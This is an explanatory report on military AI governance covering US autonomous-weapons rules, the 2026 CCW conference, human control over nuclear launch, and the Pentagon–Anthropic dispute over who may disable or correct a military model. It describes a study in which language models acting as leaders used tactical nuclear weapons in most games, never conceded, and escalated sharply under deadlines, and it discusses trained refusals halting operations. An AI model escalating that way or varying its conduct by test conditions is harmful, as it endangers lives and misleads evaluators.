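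The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work and that failures will be rare, but it sets no numerical threshold for safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI should be required to meet explicit risk thresholds like those long established for other safety-critical systems. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should pose an annual risk of death of no more than about one in 10,000 to any individual, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life.

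Khlaaf and Myers West reject competition with China as a reason to do without such limits, since Starr and others worked them out during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

A limit for power stations doesn't transfer directly to a weapon, which is meant to cause harm, but the Pentagon could set a limit on mistaken attacks. If it allowed no more than one in 10,000, the earlier rule for failure-free testing would require about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake. That would be impractical with live weapons, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations, and its quality would depend on how closely they resembled war. Even so, a numerical limit would show how much of the claimed safety is assumed.

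### The update ordered in June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The aim was to speed up the military's use of AI while respecting the chain of command. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

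The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons without waiting for new rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Congress may put some of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize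 uses" of the technology.

The draft's most useful addition may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, though it would depend on units reporting them honestly. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for judging whether weapons are reliable. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would leave fewer people to do much more work.

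### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to negotiate a binding agreement, according to the legal news service Jurist.

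Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The difference matters because a state that is willing to negotiate may still reject the result.

The United States and Russia were among the major military powers that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

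The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. Agreement would be difficult even if objections were rare. If each of the 128 members independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none of them would object is about 28%:

0.99^128 ≈ 0.28.

The conference therefore settled for a compromise that every delegation could accept. A group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and the members will wait until the draft is complete to decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

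Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. But the same states can block a binding agreement in 2028, and governments that expect a veto may weaken the text to avoid one. Armies can also keep buying autonomous weapons in the meantime, which will make a later ban more expensive for them.

### A treaty or existing law

Under the laws of war, armed forces must distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that it is already unlawful to use a weapon that cannot meet these requirements, and that a new agreement would do little except restrict weapons that might be more precise than older ones.

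Supporters reply that these rules assume a person is making the judgement. When software selects the target, it may be hard to establish whether the commander who launched the weapon, the programmer or the official who approved it failed to take precautions. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A treaty could also require specific safeguards in advance, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, whereas courts usually apply the general duties after people have died.

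Governments have still not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Just Security warns that states that define the same terms differently will struggle to write common rules or even to agree on what is happening. Checking compliance would be even harder, because inspectors can count missiles but could not tell by looking at a drone whether its operator has to approve each attack, and an army could change that setting after they left.

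This objection to relying on a treaty alone is serious, but it applies equally to voluntary norms, which the United States prefers. The US directive already limits the time and area of an attack and requires ways to deactivate a weapon. A treaty with the same provisions would require little change from American forces, but would make the provisions harder for a later administration to drop.

The CCW has occasionally worked well, as in 1995, when its members agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. Agreement was easier because few governments thought they needed such weapons. Autonomous drones are already useful in war, so they are more like landmines, for which the CCW's members could agree by consensus only on partial restrictions. Supporters of a full ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty outside the CCW and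 completed it in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

States could take the same route for autonomous weapons, which would probably produce a stronger text but bind fewer of the armies that matter most. Fear of a neighbour can also undo such a commitment. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began withdrawing from the landmine ban in 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

### Promises about nuclear launch

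Nuclear launch is the extreme case because a single mistake could kill millions of people and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. A missile fired from one continent to another takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who wanted to respond before it landed might have only a few minutes to check the warning and decide.

The case for human control rests partly on false alarms. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and because ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov could catch the error because his reasons for doubt did not come from the satellites.

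Testing can't remove the need for such a person. Suppose an automatic warning system falsely reported an attack only once in 1,000 years on average. The chance of at least one false report in 50 years would still be about 5%:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05.

Confirming even that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false alarm. Simulated attacks could speed up the testing, but a simulation includes only what its designers have thought of, and the Soviet designers had not foreseen the reflections that caused their satellites' false alarm.

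In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. It was China's first such statement with the United States. A month later Congress declared in the annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

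| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Informing and carrying out the decision | Political promise |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence law, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | A statement of American policy |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | None unless enacted |

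The statement with China is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or give either country a way to inspect the other's systems. Biden left office two months later, and either government could abandon the promise without telling anyone, so it is hard to know how reliable it is now. The published text of Trump's June 2026 memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. Russia did not join either of the international statements.

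The promises also differ in how much of the process they cover. If software wrongly reports an attack and recommends a response, a president who accepts the recommendation still controls the decision, but only in a narrow sense. The 2022 promise is better here because it includes the actions that inform the decision. The Senate draft does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill.

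### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

No government has said it wants a language model to decide on a nuclear launch, but officials might ask one for advice in a crisis. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how three models would behave as national leaders and described the results in *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The possible actions ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out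 nuclear war.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces and not whole cities, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. None of the models gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply under a deadline. An evaluator who tried only the open-ended games might have judged it a cautious adviser. This is probably the most useful result for deciding how to test such models, since a real nuclear crisis would come with a severe deadline.

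The experiment is much weaker evidence of how likely a real AI adviser would be to recommend nuclear war. With 21 games, the true rate of tactical nuclear use in this set-up could be anywhere from roughly 76% to nearly 100%, and the uncertainty is wider still because only three models took part. Payne had no human players for comparison. The list of actions included nuclear options on every turn, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, with no real people at risk. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards.

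A government that wanted to use a model this way could repeat the test with its own officials making the decisions and the model only advising them. It could then compare their choices with those of officials who had no model, to see whether the advice makes people more likely to escalate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic did not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and months of negotiations with the Pentagon over these limits failed. In February and March 2026 Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business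 with it.

Hegseth used two different laws for the designation, so two courts have considered it. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one version of the designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the wider bans. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

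On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons.

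On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, and the ruling remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

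### Who may correct a military model

The government has a strong argument against leaving a supplier in control of a model. If the company could switch it off during an operation, soldiers might die because of a commercial or political disagreement. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

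But the supplier is the organisation most likely to find a fault and know how to repair it. It can study the model's training, and it may see the same fault among thousands of civilian customers before the military notices it. Recalls work because someone with that knowledge has the power to act. In the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models, the government relied on Anthropic's ability to cut off users.

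Anthropic's restrictions could affect the military in different ways. A contract clause forbids a use but doesn't stop the software from working. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on a military computer that Anthropic cannot reach. Remote access lets the company change or disable a model that has been working normally. Katsas's concern about constrained models shutting down applies mainly to trained refusals. Removing the company's remote access would not prevent those, so the Pentagon would have to test for them before using a model.

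A weapon should sometimes stop an attack, for example when a drone has lost its target. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop if it can't complete the attack as intended and can't get further instructions. But an unexpected stop could be disastrous for a battery under missile attack, so the military needs to know in advance which conditions will stop a system, whoever chose them.

Trump's June memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to temporary waivers. Many consider this provision a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to an introduction to an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations.

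The memorandum still allows a recall, since the government can approve a correction or switch off the system, but it moves the decision from the supplier to the customer. That is defensible for weapons, because commanders know what depends on the model and the supplier usually doesn't. The weakness is that waiting for approval can delay a repair. Suppose a fault spoils one in 1,000 of a model's recommendations and staff receive 500 a day. If the government takes ten days to approve the repair and the model stays in use, staff will receive about five more bad recommendations.

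Contracts could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to report a serious fault within hours and giving a named military officer the power to suspend the model at once. The supplier would then prepare a fix, and the military would test it and keep the old version available in case the new one was worse. Neither side could secretly change the model, and the supplier could not cut it off during a battle. The arrangement would depend on suppliers reporting faults promptly, and a company that has seen the Pentagon blacklist a competitor may be slow to report them unless the contract protects it from punishment for reporting honestly.
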